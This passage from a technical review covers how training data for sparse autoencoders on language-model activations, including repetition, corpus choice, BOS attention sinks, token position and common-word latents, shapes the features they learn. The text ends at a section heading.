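Bricken and colleagues sampled activations from 40 million contexts, so a topic found in one context per million would appear in about 40 of them. They expected rarely firing features to be harder to find and used a large dataset partly to recover them. More data also made the features seem sharper and easier to interpret. As they widened the dictionary, they kept finding rarer features, which suggested they had not found all the features in even a one-layer model.

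They advised against reusing activations, and they listed both reuse and too many tokens per context among the causes of dead latents, along with a high learning rate, a small batch, too many training steps and the choice of optimiser. They published no rigorous ablations and described their evidence as anecdotal.

If the number of tokens per context had an effect in Bricken and colleagues' final setup, lack of variety is a more likely explanation than noisy batches. When a sample contains fewer distinct features, a wide dictionary has more latents than it needs, and some of them may stop firing. Noisy batches can't easily explain the effect because, after the full shuffle, even taking 1,000 tokens from each context instead of 250 would put an activation in a batch with fewer than 0.001 others from its context on average. It is also possible that they noticed the problem in earlier runs with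 less mixing.

The training recipe, rather than the data, probably caused many of the dead latents. With large dictionaries, the 2023 recipe had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) described a new recipe that left fewer than 1% of latents dead without resampling. It starts the encoder as a copy of the decoder, lets decoder directions vary in length and changes the sparsity penalty to match. The update doesn't report how many tokens were sampled from each context under the new recipe, so redundancy in the data may still have contributed to the earlier dead latents.

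### Training repeatedly on a smaller set

Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 SAEs to find out when repetition can replace new data. All were BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 32, trained on activations that layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B produced on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each SAE had roughly 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 latents and processed 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats.

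For each width and total, the researchers tried eight numbers of distinct activations, from 1/128 of the total up to all of it. At the lowest setting, the SAE went through the same stored activations 128 times. They measured EV on a million FineWeb tokens that no SAE had trained on.

Very small sets of distinct activations did badly. With 32,000 latents and a total of 128 million training activations, EV was 0.587 when only 1 million were distinct and 0.661 when all were. EV rose quickly as the set grew, then levelled off. The table shows the smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best EV at the largest total. The last column is a separate calculation that assumes the set consists of whole 1,024-token contexts.

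| Latents | Best EV | Distinct activations needed | Passes over the set | Chance of missing a topic in 1 context per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 82% |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 68% |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 46% |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 21% |

The number of distinct activations required doubles when the dictionary width doubles, staying at about 1,200 per latent. For the three narrower dictionaries, it was the same whether training used 640 million or 1.28 billion activations in total, so longer training didn't require more distinct activations. Across all the settings in the grid, replay cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. For the narrowest dictionary, storing 20 million activations takes 153GiB, compared with 9.5TiB for 1.28 billion.

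Replay also saves computation because the language model runs on less text. By the rough operation counts given earlier for Gemma 2 9B, recomputing activations takes about 13 times as much computation as training an SAE with 16,384 latents. Storing one activation for every 64 that the SAE processes would reduce the total computation by a factor of about 11. For an SAE with a million latents, most of the computation goes into training the SAE, which replay doesn't reduce.

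The same levelling-off appeared in an early and a late layer of Llama, in three Qwen3 models, and with TopK and JumpReLU. Koriagin and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,000 latents on mathematical text and on Python code, for a total of 640 million activations each. The SAEs needed 40 million distinct activations for code, the same as for web text, and 80 million for mathematics. A narrower subject therefore doesn't necessarily require less data.

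These thresholds are approximate because each set was twice the size of the one before. They also depend on the tolerance. Tightening it from 0.005 to 0.0025 doubled the required set size for three of the four widths at the 640-million total. Storage for the widest dictionary could then be reduced only by a factor of four.

### How much a repeated activation is worth

Koriagin and colleagues summarise the trade-off with a formula adapted from research on training language models with limited text. A set of $U$ distinct activations, used for a total of $N$, is worth as much as this many fresh ones:

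$$N_{\text{eff}}=U\left[1+R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right],\qquad R=\frac{N}{U}-1$$

$R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. A repeat is nearly as good as new data while $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, but further passes add almost nothing once $R$ is much larger, and the set is never worth more than $U(1+R^*)$ fresh activations. The fitted $R^*$ is about 24 for the narrowest dictionary and 8 for the widest, so wide dictionaries benefit less from repetition.

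For the narrowest dictionary, 64 passes over 20 million activations give $R=63$ and an effective count of about 466 million. By this formula, the replayed data is worth only 36% as much as 1.28 billion fresh activations. This has little effect on EV because more data barely improves it by that point. In the fitted law, limited data adds $0.44\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}$ to the unexplained variance, with $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions. This comes to 0.023 with replay and 0.015 without it. The measured gap in EV was smaller than the law predicts, at under 0.005.

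The law fits the 96 runs closely, with a typical error of 0.005 in EV, though that is as large as the tolerance used to define the plateau. For six of the twelve combinations of width and total, the set size chosen using the law was the next size up from the one chosen using the measurements, which is a safer error than choosing too small a set.

### What explained variance misses

Rare features contribute very little to EV. Suppose a feature is present in one activation in a million and accounts for 10% of the variance there. Missing it lowers EV by 0.0000001. An SAE could miss 50,000 such features and still be within the 0.005 tolerance, and the two narrower dictionaries have fewer than 50,000 latents. The plateau shows that an SAE has enough data to reconstruct typical activations, but it gives almost no information about coverage of rare topics.

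Koriagin and colleagues ran SAEBench on 24 of the SAEs, with eight set sizes for each of the three narrower widths. Sparse probing scores hardly changed with set size. Automated interpretability scores were high at every set size, but they came close to their best only with two to four times as many distinct activations as EV required.

Feature absorption got worse as the number of distinct activations rose, for dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 latents. One possible reason is that varied data helps the SAE learn more narrow latents, such as one for "short", which can then absorb the "starts with S" direction. Nobody has tested this explanation, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million activations.

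Each setting had only one run, so a modest rise in absorption could be due to chance. This is less of a concern for EV, which barely varied between seeds in Li's experiment.

The paper also reports the number of activations without giving the number of contexts or the tokens taken from each. Its 20 million activations could come from 19,500 contexts or from several hundred thousand. If the number of tokens per context stayed the same across set sizes, contexts and activations increased together, and the plateau could reflect either. Sampling 64 tokens per context might reach the plateau with fewer activations than keeping all 1,024.

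*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* varies the number of tokens per context instead. Its smallest budget, 5 million activations, takes 1% of each fresh buffer, or about ten tokens from each 1,024-token context. If the text was the same at every budget, those activations came from roughly 488,000 contexts. Coverage was excellent for such a small sample and reconstruction was good, but only 2% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents closely matched one from the 500-million-activation run. For an SAE with an ordinary ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, the share was 28%, rising to 47% at 50 million activations.

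Training length may explain part of that gap. The paper states that every budget had the same number of optimisation steps and that the SAE used each activation once. With batches of 2,048, using each activation once takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and about 244,000 for 500 million. The two statements conflict unless the batches were smaller or the language model processed far more text than the budgets imply. If the runs with small budgets were shorter, their latents had less time to settle.

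The paper also doesn't compare two 500-million runs, which would show how high the matching score could go given the usual variation between seeds.

### Does replay contradict the earlier advice?

Both papers found that many passes over a small dataset do harm, and they disagree only about repeating a large one. On reconstruction, the newer evidence is much stronger because it comes from a controlled grid of runs, while no published ablation supported the older advice.

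But Bricken and colleagues wanted to find rare features, and the newer paper didn't measure how many its SAEs found. It also didn't report how the number of dead latents changed with repetition, so the old warning about dead latents remains untested. Repetition might do less damage to its BatchTopK SAEs than it did in 2023, because they trained with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned an SAE for physics, in one version by training it repeatedly on a seed set of only 9,200 tokens from physics papers. This improved results on other physics papers but worsened them on physics questions written as instructions. They suspected that the SAE had fitted the format of the papers. The set was thousands of times smaller than the ones Koriagin and colleagues recommend, so repetition may not cause the same harm in sets of that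 size. But Koriagin and colleagues always tested on the same kind of text they trained on, so they could not have detected this harm.

Replay can be combined with wide coverage. A script could save 64 random activations from each 1,024-token context until it had 20 million, then train on them 64 times. The language model would process 320 million tokens, a quarter of the number needed for 1.28 billion fresh activations, and storage would stay at 153GiB. The sample would span 312,500 contexts, compared with about 19,500 if the script saved every activation from each context. Comparing an SAE trained on this set with one trained on 20 million activations from whole contexts would show how much the number of contexts matters, but neither paper includes that comparison.

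### Choosing the corpus

Collecting more of the same text doesn't guarantee a latent for a rare concept, even when the concept is in the sample. The dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training allocates them where they reduce the loss most. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Muhamed and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens may take a billion latents. Making the concept more common in the corpus avoids this limit.

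*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tests that idea by comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had an EV of about 81% on its own kind of text and 74 to 75% on the other.

The test also used the refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's best latent fired mainly at the end of harmful requests, while the Pile SAE's closest match seemed to respond to any mention of harm. Harmful requests are rare in the Pile, so a latent for them would barely reduce the loss.

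The training corpus mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or chat model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. Each combination of corpus and model had only one SAE, so small differences could be due to chance, but the gap of 32 latents to one probably isn't.

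*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares how the corpus and the random seed affect the features SAEs learn from GPT-2 small. Between 6% and 29% of features matched when the corpus changed, and 55% to 83% matched when only the seed changed. The lowest figure, unsurprisingly, came from comparing simple children's stories with a broad web mixture. But even SAEs trained on two broad mixtures, the Pile and RedPajama, matched on only 29% of features. The matching method allows several latents to share a counterpart, so these percentages are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

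O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text, using 49 million tokens of questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size and sparsity. If the test text was also medical, some of this gain comes from testing on the kind of text the SAEs were trained on, as in the Qwen comparison. The widest SAE, with about a million latents, had fewer than 50 activations per latent, far below the 1,200 or so that the web-text experiments suggest. Its rarer latents therefore deserve more suspicion, even if its reconstructions are good.

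For a general-purpose SAE, the obvious corpus is the language model's own training data, but developers often don't release it. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) instead uses text generated by the model, on the theory that the model has learned the distribution of its training data. This avoids text unlike anything the model was trained on, but it doesn't make rare topics more common.

### Giving rare examples more weight

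Training only on specialised text gives up general coverage. A milder option is to add text on one topic to an ordinary corpus. Anthropic's September 2024 *Circuits Updates* reported that the 34-million-latent SAE had few features specific to biological weapons. After the team added synthetic text on the subject to the training data, more specific features appeared, and one of them became the most important for recognising harmful prompts. The update describes this result as preliminary and gives no figures for the amount of text added or the effect on features for other topics.

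Muhamed and colleagues used their 9,200 physics tokens to automatically retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text, then fine-tuned a general SAE on the retrieved text. Retrieving documents by meaning worked better than matching words, particularly on the instruction-style test, and fine-tuning on unselected web text did worst. The SAE trained on text retrieved by meaning also had latents associated with more of the rare words in physics papers.

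They also changed the loss so that poorly reconstructed activations count for more. For losses $L_1,\ldots,L_N$ in a batch, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde L=\frac1t\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right)$$

As $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 99 activations have a loss of 0.2 and one has a loss of 1.0. The high-loss activation has 1% of the weight in an ordinary average, but about 97% with $t=10$. Muhamed and colleagues found that the tilted loss improved the detection of rare concepts but somewhat reduced fine control over individual ones. An activation can also have a high loss because it is corrupted or unusually large, and the tilted loss gives it the same extra weight as a rare concept.

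Selecting for diversity has a similar drawback. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tests farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. Unlike retrieval, this method needs no examples of the desired topic. It produced higher automated interpretability scores than random sampling in 79% of matched comparisons, but worse reconstruction. The activations it chose from Gemma 2 2B had norms 19 to 29% larger on average than those in the full stream, and the bias was strongest when the method kept the fewest activations. An activation with a large norm can be far from the others even when its text is about nothing unusual.

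## How do token position, special tokens and common words bias the dictionary?

The loss adds up squared errors over every sampled activation, so an activation's length matters in ordinary training as well as in farthest-point sampling. Whether or not the activations are shuffled, an SAE lowers its loss most by fitting those that are long, common or both.

### How one token can dominate a context

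Suppose the BOS token's activation is 100 times as long as each of the others in a 1,024-token context. Its squared length is 10,000 times theirs, so it accounts for 10,000/11,023, or 91%, of the context's total squared length. The share is larger in shorter contexts because they have fewer other tokens.

| Length of BOS relative to other tokens | Share in 64-token contexts | Share in 128-token contexts | Share in 1,024-token contexts |
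|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 61% | 44% | 9% |
| 20 times | 86% | 76% | 28% |
| 100 times | 99% | 99% | 91% |

If the SAE reconstructs the longest of these BOS activations with an error of 1% of the activation's length, the squared error is as large as if it had missed an ordinary activation completely.

BOS is easy to fit, though. It comes first and can draw information only from itself, so its activation at a given layer is the same in every text, and a single latent can reproduce it. That probably explains why Bussmann and colleagues' SAE used so few latents for BOS.

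BOS distorts the measurements more than it distorts the dictionary. In the 91% example, an SAE that reconstructs BOS perfectly and explains 70% of the variance of all other tokens would have an EV of about 0.97. Two SAEs could therefore have nearly the same EV even if one reconstructs ordinary words much better than the other.

Keeping BOS in training can also upset the balance between reconstruction and sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations by a fixed number so that their mean squared length is 1. With BOS included, that number would be about 3.3 times too large for ordinary tokens. Their squared errors would shrink by a factor of 11 while the sparsity penalty stayed the same, so the SAE would use far fewer latents on them. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), an open collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, scales by the mean length instead. Including BOS would then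 shrink the squared errors by a factor of only 1.2. Both groups leave BOS out of training, so neither has the problem.

### Why first tokens have such large activations

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. A head gives every available token a weight, and the weights must add up to one, so the head has to assign weight even when there is nothing useful to gather. Much of it then usually goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* found that in one layer of a robot-control model, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token received 78% of the attention on average across heads.

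Attention sinks on the first token may also keep the model from blending its tokens together too much across many layers, according to an argument cited in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026).

The sink token usually has a few enormous entries in its activation vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they arise in Llama and Qwen models:

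1. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes its activation towards one particular direction.
2. One or two early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, greatly amplify anything in that direction. They write the result into a handful of entries.
3. The residual stream carries those entries forward, and the contributions of later blocks are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.
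4. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks add values of the opposite sign and cancel them.

The problem therefore depends on where the SAE sits. In Qwen3 8B, the large entries appear in the seventh of 36 layers and last until the final two, so an SAE on a middle layer would receive them but one on the third layer would not. A transcoder that takes its input after the model's normalisation step would also avoid them, because that step gives every activation about the same length.

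A token's tendency to produce the large entries depends much more on being first in the input than on being the BOS token. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary at the start of the input, more than 98% of tokens produced the large entries in every model. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and newlines sometimes do, because in some early heads they attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token does.

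Published measurements usually give the size of the largest entry, but the loss depends on the length of the whole vector. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports that one BOS entry was 1,049 to 3,784 times the median entry. In a vector of 2,048 numbers whose other entries follow a bell curve, this would make BOS roughly 16 to 56 times as long as an ordinary activation. BOS would then account for between a fifth and three-quarters of the total squared length of the activations in a 1,024-token context. A factor of 100 is somewhat extreme by this estimate, but a shorter BOS activation can still distort the loss.

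The ratio also varies between models. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), BOS in Gemma 7B is long from the start, and the disparity arises because the model shortens the other tokens, then lengthens them again in late layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models, changing one setting at a time. The largest entry was 3,818 in the standard design, 12,275 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 520 when they normalised the output of each block as well as its input. The last change left attention sinks nearly as common as before. A filter that suits one model may therefore be unnecessary or too weak for another.

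### What to do with special tokens

He and colleagues put a beginning-of-text token before every document but exclude its activation and that of the end-of-text token from SAE training. The language model still needs the beginning-of-text token in its input because it uses that token as an attention sink. Lieberum and colleagues exclude special tokens from both training and evaluation. For their chat SAEs, they also exclude the fixed tokens that open the user's turn, because these have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

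Filtering by token name fails if a pipeline doesn't add BOS, because the first ordinary word becomes the sink and the filter keeps it. Zhuo and colleagues' length filter would remove that word only if its activation were more than 20 times the average length. A first token with an activation exactly 20 times as long as the others would pass, and in a 128-token context it would hold 76% of the total squared length. A more reliable rule is to drop the first position whatever token is there, then check the rest for full stops or newlines whose activations have unusual lengths.

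No published experiment seems to compare otherwise identical SAEs trained with and without BOS, or to measure what happens when an SAE trained without BOS is applied to it. The encoder's arithmetic gives a rough idea of the second case. Suppose a latent fires on an ordinary activation only if the activation's cosine similarity with the latent's encoder direction is at least 0.3. For an activation 100 times as long, 0.003 is enough. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, about 44% of random directions have at least that cosine similarity with any given vector. If encoder directions were random, around 7,000 of an SAE's 16,384 latents would fire on a BOS activation of that length.

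A TopK SAE would still keep only $k$ latents, but their values could be enormous. The top activating examples for one of these latents might all be BOS tokens. Anyone using such an SAE should ignore its output on BOS. When substituting reconstructions into the language model to test them, they should also keep the original BOS activation, since a poor reconstruction could disrupt the attention sink in every later layer.

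### Early and late positions

SAEs do best on the first few ordinary tokens of a text. Lieberum and colleagues measured the reconstruction error at each position for SAEs with 131,072 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. It started close to zero and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. What happened next depended on which part of the layer the SAE reconstructed:

- In the residual stream, the error kept rising and levelled off gradually.
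- In the attention output, it also kept rising but was nearly flat after 100 tokens.
- In the feed-forward output, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly.

They suggest that attention carries information from far back in the text, which accumulates, while feed-forward blocks do more local work, such as recognising short phrases. When they inserted the reconstructions into the language model, the effect of position on its predictions was much less clear because the measurements were noisy.

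Early activations are easier to learn partly because there are fewer distinct ones. The first token after BOS has one possible activation for each vocabulary entry, or about 256,000 in Gemma. Eight billion training activations from 1,024-token contexts include about 7.8 million from this position, so each vocabulary entry appears there about 30 times on average. The first two tokens together have about 65 billion possible combinations. This is consistent with Lubana and colleagues' finding that activations spread over more dimensions later in a text.

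Context length determines how much of the training data comes from these easy positions.

| Tokens per context | Share with fewer than 10 tokens before them | Share with at least 100 tokens before them |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16% | 0% |
| 128 | 8% | 22% |
| 256 | 4% | 61% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 90% |

Gao and colleagues used 64-token contexts, so their SAEs never trained on an activation with more than 63 tokens before it. If GPT-4 has a feature for a phrase that last appeared 300 tokens ago, that feature would never activate in these contexts. Short contexts make it easier to fill a batch with unrelated text, but so does keeping a random sample of tokens from each long context.

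Truncating documents introduces another bias. He et al. kept only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, so a long scientific paper would contribute its abstract and introduction but not its results or bibliography. Taking the 1,024 tokens from a random place in each document would cover these parts as well.

### Longer texts than the SAE trained on

He et al. tested their SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length. The average error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. L0 could rise because they had replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training. The error levelled off towards the end of the documents.

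This decline is fairly mild, and longer context may not explain all of it. The test documents came from a collection of long texts, whereas the SAEs had trained on the openings of documents from a general web mixture. Later positions in the test therefore differed from the training data in subject and style as well as in the number of preceding tokens. Comparing the same passages with 1,000 and 7,000 tokens of preceding text would separate the effect of context length from that of subject and style.

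The failure is much worse in GPT-2. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) examines an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on 128-token contexts. The SAE's input was the residual stream before the first layer, which in GPT-2 is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Chughtai and Lau could therefore calculate every possible input and identify exactly what each latent responds to.

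One study looked for latents that track position by averaging each latent's value over all tokens at each position and scoring the latent by its highest average. Only about 50 latents scored highly. Most of these fired over a range of positions, but the first few positions each had their own latent, sometimes several. Later in the context, adjacent position vectors are very similar, so sharing a latent between them loses little accuracy.

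Beyond position 128, the reconstruction error was higher than for a random vector of similar length. The position latents fired as if the tokens were much earlier in the text, and latents for particular tokens also began to misfire. For example, one that should respond to arrows also fired on the word fragment "leep". The SAE had not been trained on the later position vectors, so it had no latents for them and had not learned to keep them from activating other latents.

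Chughtai and Lau note that SAEs on Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, do not seem to have this problem. Rotary embeddings encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so they add no separate position vector to the residual stream. The GPT-2 result also comes from the simplest possible input, while deeper layers mix position with meaning. The result is good evidence that an SAE can break outside its training range, but He and colleagues' result is a better guide to newer models. Chughtai and Lau think a little extra training on longer contexts might repair their SAE, and He and colleagues expect the same for theirs, but neither group tried it.

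### Latents that track position in newer models

Models with rotary embeddings still represent position. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens, projected each activation onto each of these latents' directions, and compared the projections with the token's distance from the start of the context, the last newline and the last full stop.

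Some latents tracked a token's distance from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context, with an absolute rank correlation above 0.4. Sentence and paragraph latents were common before layer 10, whereas context latents appeared throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond to newlines that the researchers added only for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph breaks.

Many frequently firing latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be above or below average. For example, one latent might fire early in a context and the other late.

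To test whether these frequent latents were a side effect of SAE training, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the latents' directions from the layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned very few frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer latents had no such effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of frequent latents either. The frequent latents evidently reflect something in the model's activations.

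Position latents, though not mistakes, take up some of the limited number of places for active latents. The firing rates of all latents add up to L0, the average number active per token. Twenty latents that each fire on 30% of tokens therefore contribute six to L0, or 12% if L0 is 50. Under TopK, latents for the text's meaning cannot use those places. An SAE trained on 64-token contexts could use just as many places for position and learn to distinguish only the first 64 positions.

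SAEs similarly learn latents for directions along which activations vary widely. In Sun, Stolfo and colleagues' SAEs, one pair of latents reproduced most of the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation. Changing the dictionary's width or L0 did not remove this pair or add many more like it. Other frequent latents did not simply follow the directions of greatest variation, and the paper explains fewer than half of them.

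### Common words and phrases

Competition for latents favours common words over rare topics. Suppose "the" makes up one token in 20, and a marine science topic is present in one token in 20,000. To reduce total error as much as a latent for "the", a marine science latent would have to remove 1,000 times as much error each time it fired.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, argue that this advantage shapes much of the dictionary. They estimate that in Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2, 35 to 45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences. Tokens that occurred more often in web text had lower reconstruction error and needed fewer latents.

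Their explanation is that some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others, and that an activation depends heavily on the last few tokens, even in deep layers. Running GPT-2 on only the last three tokens usually approximated the activation from the full text well. Across the models and layers they tested, at least a fifth of activations were closer to the activation their own token produces by itself than to the one any other token produces by itself.

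To find latents tied to single tokens, they gave the model BOS followed by each vocabulary token in turn. In layer 8, 76% of latents responded to at least one token. This test probably overstates the problem, because a latent for mathematical writing might also respond to "theorem" on its own. The more telling result is that only a minority of the layer's latents failed to respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. The researchers found the meanings of these latents more interesting.

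### Giving each token its own vector

Dooms and Wilhelm propose to take token identity out of the dictionary's work. Their SAE has a lookup table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}+W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The encoder is unchanged. Each entry in the table starts out proportional to the model's activation for that token directly after BOS. The latents then only have to represent the part of the activation that can't be predicted from the token alone.

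On layer 8 of GPT-2, SAEs with the table needed about 25% fewer active latents than ordinary SAEs to reach the same reconstruction quality. Across the GPT-2 layers tested, they reached the ordinary SAE's final scores six to ten times faster during training. In the same BOS test, fewer than 5% of their latents responded to any single token.

They also inserted reconstructions into Pythia-1.4B and measured how much the language model's loss rose.

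| Layer | Rise in loss, ordinary TopK | Rise in loss, with lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The table removed 41% of the rise at layer 12 but only 22% at layer 20, which is consistent with token identity mattering less in later layers. However, GPT-2 showed no clear decline with depth, and the Pythia SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens.

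These comparisons somewhat favor the new design. GPT-2's vocabulary adds about 50,000 directions to a dictionary of 12,288, and the count of active latents excludes the table. A much wider ordinary SAE would be a fairer baseline. The table would also be unwieldy in models with large vocabularies. For Gemma 2 2B, it would hold about eight times as many numbers as an SAE with 16,384 latents, though a table of only the most common tokens would be smaller.

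It is less certain that the freed latents learn better features. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents from each SAE without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average for TopK SAEs was 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it, but they advise caution because the sample was small. The table also doesn't directly address two-token sequences, which would need a much larger table.

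### Are single-token latents just features that have not yet split?

Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that many latents in small dictionaries each fired on every instance of a particular token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. This puzzled them because they had trained their SAEs on a feed-forward layer, and the model could make the same predictions from the token without using that layer.

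Bricken and colleagues concluded that the model had many features for "P" in different contexts and that the small dictionary had merged them. Wider dictionaries split them up. In one, more than 100 latents responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text, such as mathematics or physics. Bricken and colleagues thought the model itself might have combined features like "the" in physics text, because they would let it predict the next word more sharply than separate features for "the" and physics could.

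On this account, a wider dictionary should reduce single-token latents. Dooms and Wilhelm found nearly the opposite in the residual stream of GPT-2, where latents in wider SAEs responded to fewer distinct tokens. The two observations are compatible if widening the dictionary first separates tokens from one another and then separates the uses of each token. The observations also come from different parts of a model, and the residual stream carries token identity much more directly than a feed-forward layer does.

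Keeping only a tenth of the activations for "the" could help distinguish between the explanations. If frequency is responsible, fewer latents should be devoted to the word. If the model really has many features for "the", most of those latents should remain, provided the dictionary is wide enough. Neither paper reports this experiment.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their trained model, which destroyed what it had learned but kept the overall range of weights. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. The SAE still learned many single-token latents, including ones for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them.

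Even a randomised model gives each token its own vector, and its later layers preserve some of the differences between these vectors. A latent that fires on the word "nature" is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about nature. It would still tend to score well on automated interpretability, because the description "the word nature" predicts almost perfectly where it fires. A high average score could reflect a dictionary full of such latents, so it should be compared with the score of an SAE trained on a randomised model.

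### Testing supposed reasoning features

Latents tied to common words can be mistaken for more abstract features. Several groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing latents on step-by-step solutions and ordinary text, then picking those that differ most. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such words alone could explain the difference.

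They begin with a simplified model of why an SAE might prefer the words. An activation during reasoning is $h=a\,v_1+b\,g$, where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread at random over $n$ other directions. Even if the dictionary contains all these directions, an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ removes small values. The expected squared length that survives from the varied part is at most

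$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt n}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. With $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the cue keeps 56% of its squared length. The varied part can keep at most 48% when it covers 16 directions and at most 0.3% when it covers 144. Both parts start with the same average squared length, but the penalty almost eliminates the one that is spread thinly. A real SAE could learn new directions for common patterns of reasoning, so this is a possible cause rather than a proof that it happens.

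Ma and colleagues chose the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the tokens that most activated each latent and inserted a few of those tokens into ordinary text. In some versions of the test, they also added short phrases or the words that usually came before the token. They measured the rise in activation in standard deviations and kept the largest rise from all the versions.

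Between 45 and 90% of the latents responded to the inserted text. This includes latents whose activation rose by as little as 0.2 standard deviations, which is easy to detect in a large sample but too small to account for a feature. In the 14 combinations for the three main models, activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations in 23 to 66% of latents. The label "reasoning" is hard to defend for these latents without further evidence.

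For the latents that had not responded, a language model then wrote ordinary text meant to activate them and reworded reasoning text so that it would not. None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

That standard is strict, since a useful but imperfect reasoning feature could fail it. Ma and colleagues also cut every text into 64-token pieces, which would make them miss any latent that depends on an argument several hundred tokens long. Their method of choosing candidates favours distinctive wording, so they could also have missed a better feature elsewhere in the dictionary.

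The study did not vary the SAEs' training data, so it can't show that common words in that data caused the problem. One of the SAEs was trained on chatbot conversations and reasoning text. Of its candidates, 77% responded to inserted tokens on one dataset and 59% on the other, both well within the range for the other models. More reasoning text in the training data apparently does not guarantee latents that respond to reasoning rather than to the words common in it.

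## Why does shuffling leave co-occurring features mixed?

Features that often occur together, like reasoning and the word "wait", can be hard for a researcher to tell apart. An SAE can also combine their directions in a single latent, and shuffling can't prevent this.

Every activation from a French statute contains features for French and for legal text, so the activations resemble each other. Shuffling breaks up this within-context correlation by spreading the activations over many batches. But each activation still contains both features, which is feature co-occurrence. Even if a batch held one activation from each of 4,096 random texts, French and legal text would occur together about as often as they do in the whole corpus.

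### How one latent learns two features

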